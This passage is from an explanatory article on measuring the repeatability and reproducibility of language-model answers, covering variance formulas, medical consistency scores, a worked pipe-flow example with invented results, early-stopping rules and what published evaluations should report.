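$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{bv}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVK}$$

The $\sigma_v^2$ term covers wordings that raise or lower the score on all questions, and the $\sigma_{bv}^2$ term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. The last term is the variation between runs of one wording. Adding questions does not reduce the $\sigma_v^2$ term, so a very large test with a single prompt can give a precise estimate of a score that holds only for that prompt.

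Suppose the four variances are 0.04, 0.0004, 0.03 and 0.14. With 100 questions, running one wording ten times gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Running five wordings twice each also takes 1,000 calls but reduces the standard error to 2.6 points. The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the ways people would ask.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a version of this formula that also includes temperature and the choice of model. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for less than 3%. Running every question three times left the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the same budget on more questions and, once those ran out, on more wordings.

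When language models grade the answers, the choice of judge can matter more than other design choices. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance. Using three wordings and three judges lowered the standard error by 49%, and a design with 13 times as many calls lowered it by only another 5%.

### A framework from medicine

Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers of AI-enabled medical software measure both repeatability and reproducibility. In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) defined scores for both in language models and measured reproducibility across different prompts about the same case.

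Each score has two versions. The semantic version uses the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The internal version uses the entropy of the token probabilities, which measures how uncertain the next token is at each step.

The study used 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, without their answer options, and 90 cases of real patients with rare diseases. Three models answered each case 100 times with each of five prompts, producing 912,000 responses. The prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as listing possible diagnoses or updating a probability with new evidence.

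Scores varied less across the rare-disease cases than across the exam questions. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets. On the exam questions, GPT-4's repeatability and reproducibility generally didn't differ between correct and incorrect diagnoses, except that internal repeatability with the intuitive-reasoning prompt was higher for correct ones. But the correctness labels came from answers in an earlier study, not from the 100 new runs, which could hide a real connection between consistency and correctness.

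The scores are also weak measures of agreement. The contradictory pairs of answers that Hoche and colleagues constructed would average about 0.955 on the rescaled semantic measure. Internal reproducibility compares only the average entropy under each prompt, so two prompts that led to different diagnoses could get a perfect score if the model was equally uncertain under both.

In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked two chatbots 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times in the original wording and 30 times in each of five reasoning styles. GPT-5 scored 0.932 for repeatability and 0.962 for reproducibility, so its answers seem to have agreed more when the prompt changed than when it stayed the same.

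The repeatability score (0.932) and the reproducibility score (0.962) are not comparable, because the first is calculated from single answers and the second from averages of the 30 answers to each prompt. Averaging removes most of the random variation. If the reasoning style made no difference, the reproducibility score would be about 0.997, so the lower score shows that style did make a difference. A fair test would use single answers for both scores. Assuming that GPT-5's answers were as repeatable in each style as in the original wording, single answers in different styles would score about 0.90, which is below the repeatability score.

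### Testing one engineering calculation

Suppose an engineer wants to know the pressure drop along a straight, level pipe. The pipe is 100 metres long and 50 millimetres wide inside, water flows through it at 2 metres per second, and the Darcy friction factor, which measures drag from the wall, is 0.02. The engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Record the model's exact version, the date and all settings. Turn off memory and web search.
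2. Decide how to compare answers before seeing any. Here the engineer converts them to kilopascals, rounds to two significant figures and counts missing or truncated answers separately.
3. Write four wordings and make sure that each contains the same data, including the word "Darcy".
4. Run each wording ten times in fresh conversations. Mix the order of the wordings, so that a change on the server does not affect only one of them.
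5. Compute the modal share and its interval for each wording.
6. Check the leading answer with a method that doesn't depend on the model.

These results are invented:

| Wording | 80 kPa | 320 kPa | Modal share | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72–1.00 |
| Data in a list | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72–1.00 |
| Informal | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60–0.98 |
| Question before the data | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.40–0.89 |

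Across the four wordings, 36 of 40 runs give 80 kPa. The Wilson interval for that share is 0.77 to 0.96, but it applies only to these wordings. An interval that covers other wordings has to be based on the spread of the four modal shares, and its lower limit would be about 0.67.

The last wording looks worse than the others, but the evidence is weak. If the wording made no difference, at least three of the four answers of 320 kPa would come from a single wording about 17% of the time. Ten or twenty more runs of the last wording would help show whether it is worse.

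The engineer should also read some of the runs that gave 320 kPa. Some textbooks use the Fanning friction factor, which is a quarter of the Darcy factor, and their formula multiplies by four to compensate. Using the Darcy factor in that formula makes the answer four times too high.

For the independent check, the engineer can set aside the stated friction factor and estimate one from the speed, the diameter and the viscosity of water. A handbook formula for smooth pipes gives a friction factor of about 0.018, which implies a pressure drop of about 71 kPa. The drop would be somewhat higher in a slightly rough pipe, so 80 kPa is plausible and 320 kPa is not. Since the runs and the check both support 80 kPa, the engineer can use it.

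Other results would call for other actions:

| Answers | Independent check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all agree, in every wording | Supports the answer | Use the answer |
| Nearly all agree, in every wording | Contradicts the answer | Don't use it. Find the step where the two methods differ, because more runs will probably repeat the error |
| Nearly all agree, in every wording | Not available | Use it only if a mistake would be cheap, or if marked answers to similar questions show that agreement is a good guide |
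| Agree within each wording but differ between wordings | Any | Look for an ambiguity, rewrite the question and test again |
| Two common answers within one wording | Supports one of them | Find where the runs diverge, then use the supported answer |
| Many different answers | Any | Don't use the model's answer. Split the problem into smaller steps or use another method |
| Many missing or truncated answers | Any | Fix the format or the length limit and start again |

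### Stopping early

Forty runs cost about forty times as much as one, so researchers have looked for ways to stop sooner. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains a stopping rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, the rule estimates the probability that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited runs. The estimate is the share of a Beta($v_1+1$, $v_2+1$) distribution that lies above 0.5, which is 94% at 3 votes to 0 and 97% at 4 to 0. A tester who requires 95% can stop after four identical answers, or at 6 to 1 if one answer differs.

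Checking the votes after every run weakens this rule, because each check is another chance for the tester to be misled. If a model gives two answers equally often, the rule will declare one of them the leader by the seventh run about 19% of the time.

Stricter rules limit the total chance of error however often the tester looks. One is the Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proposed in 2025. Let $S_n$ be the number of runs that gave the candidate answer minus the number that gave anything else. According to *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026), the tester can stop at an error rate of $\epsilon$ when $S_n$ reaches approximately

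$$\sqrt{2n\left(\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}\ln n\right)}$$

With an $\epsilon$ of 5%, this takes nine identical answers instead of four, plus some earlier runs to choose the candidate answer. The certificate applies only to answers that the model gives more than half the time. *CITE* (2026) offers a rule for the weaker claim that an answer is the most common one, which could be true of an answer with a 40% share. The certificate's usual guarantee assumes independent runs, so it fails if earlier answers are in the model's context.

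Early stopping can greatly reduce the number of runs. In *CGES*, Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) combined the answers with confidence scores to decide when to stop, which cut the average number of runs from 16.0 to 6.7 on five reasoning tests. Accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of a majority vote over all 16 runs.

These rules suit a tester who only wants the most common answer, but they distort measurements of agreement because they tend to end sampling just after a streak of matching answers. A model with a true modal share of 0.70 will give its most common answer in all of the first four runs 24% of the time. A tester who stopped there would record a modal share of 1.00. To measure agreement, the tester should choose the number of runs in advance.

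### What a published result should state

Standards for such tests are still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge, and NIST took comments on a draft guide until March 2026. A reader who wants to interpret or repeat a test needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and the company that hosted it |
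| Date | The first and last day of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning level, length limit, search and memory, with any unknown setting marked as unknown |
| Prompts | The full text of every wording and of any instructions sent with it |
| Runs | The number for each question and wording, whether the tester chose it in advance, and how many runs failed |
| Scoring rule | How the tester extracted, converted and compared the answers, and who or what marked them |
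| Intervals | The method, the confidence level and the kinds of variation they cover |

Error bars are easy to leave vague. On the invented 100-question test with ten runs, an author could write any of three figures after a plus-or-minus sign: the total score's standard deviation from run to run (4.1 points), the standard error of the ten-run average for these 100 questions (1.3 points), or its standard error for questions of this kind in general (2.4 points). *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist under which authors should state what their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Miller also recommends giving the number of questions and, if some of them belong together, the number of groups. On DROP, a test with several questions about each passage of text, allowing for the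 groups tripled the standard error.

Missing runs can also affect scores. The LeetCode study first reported a pass^5 of 47.5% for GPT-4.1, which is impossible with 100 problems. According to the revised paper, all five requests for one problem returned no response, so the score was 47 out of 99. Zhou and colleagues now exclude that problem for every model and have published the result of each run so that others can recalculate the scores.
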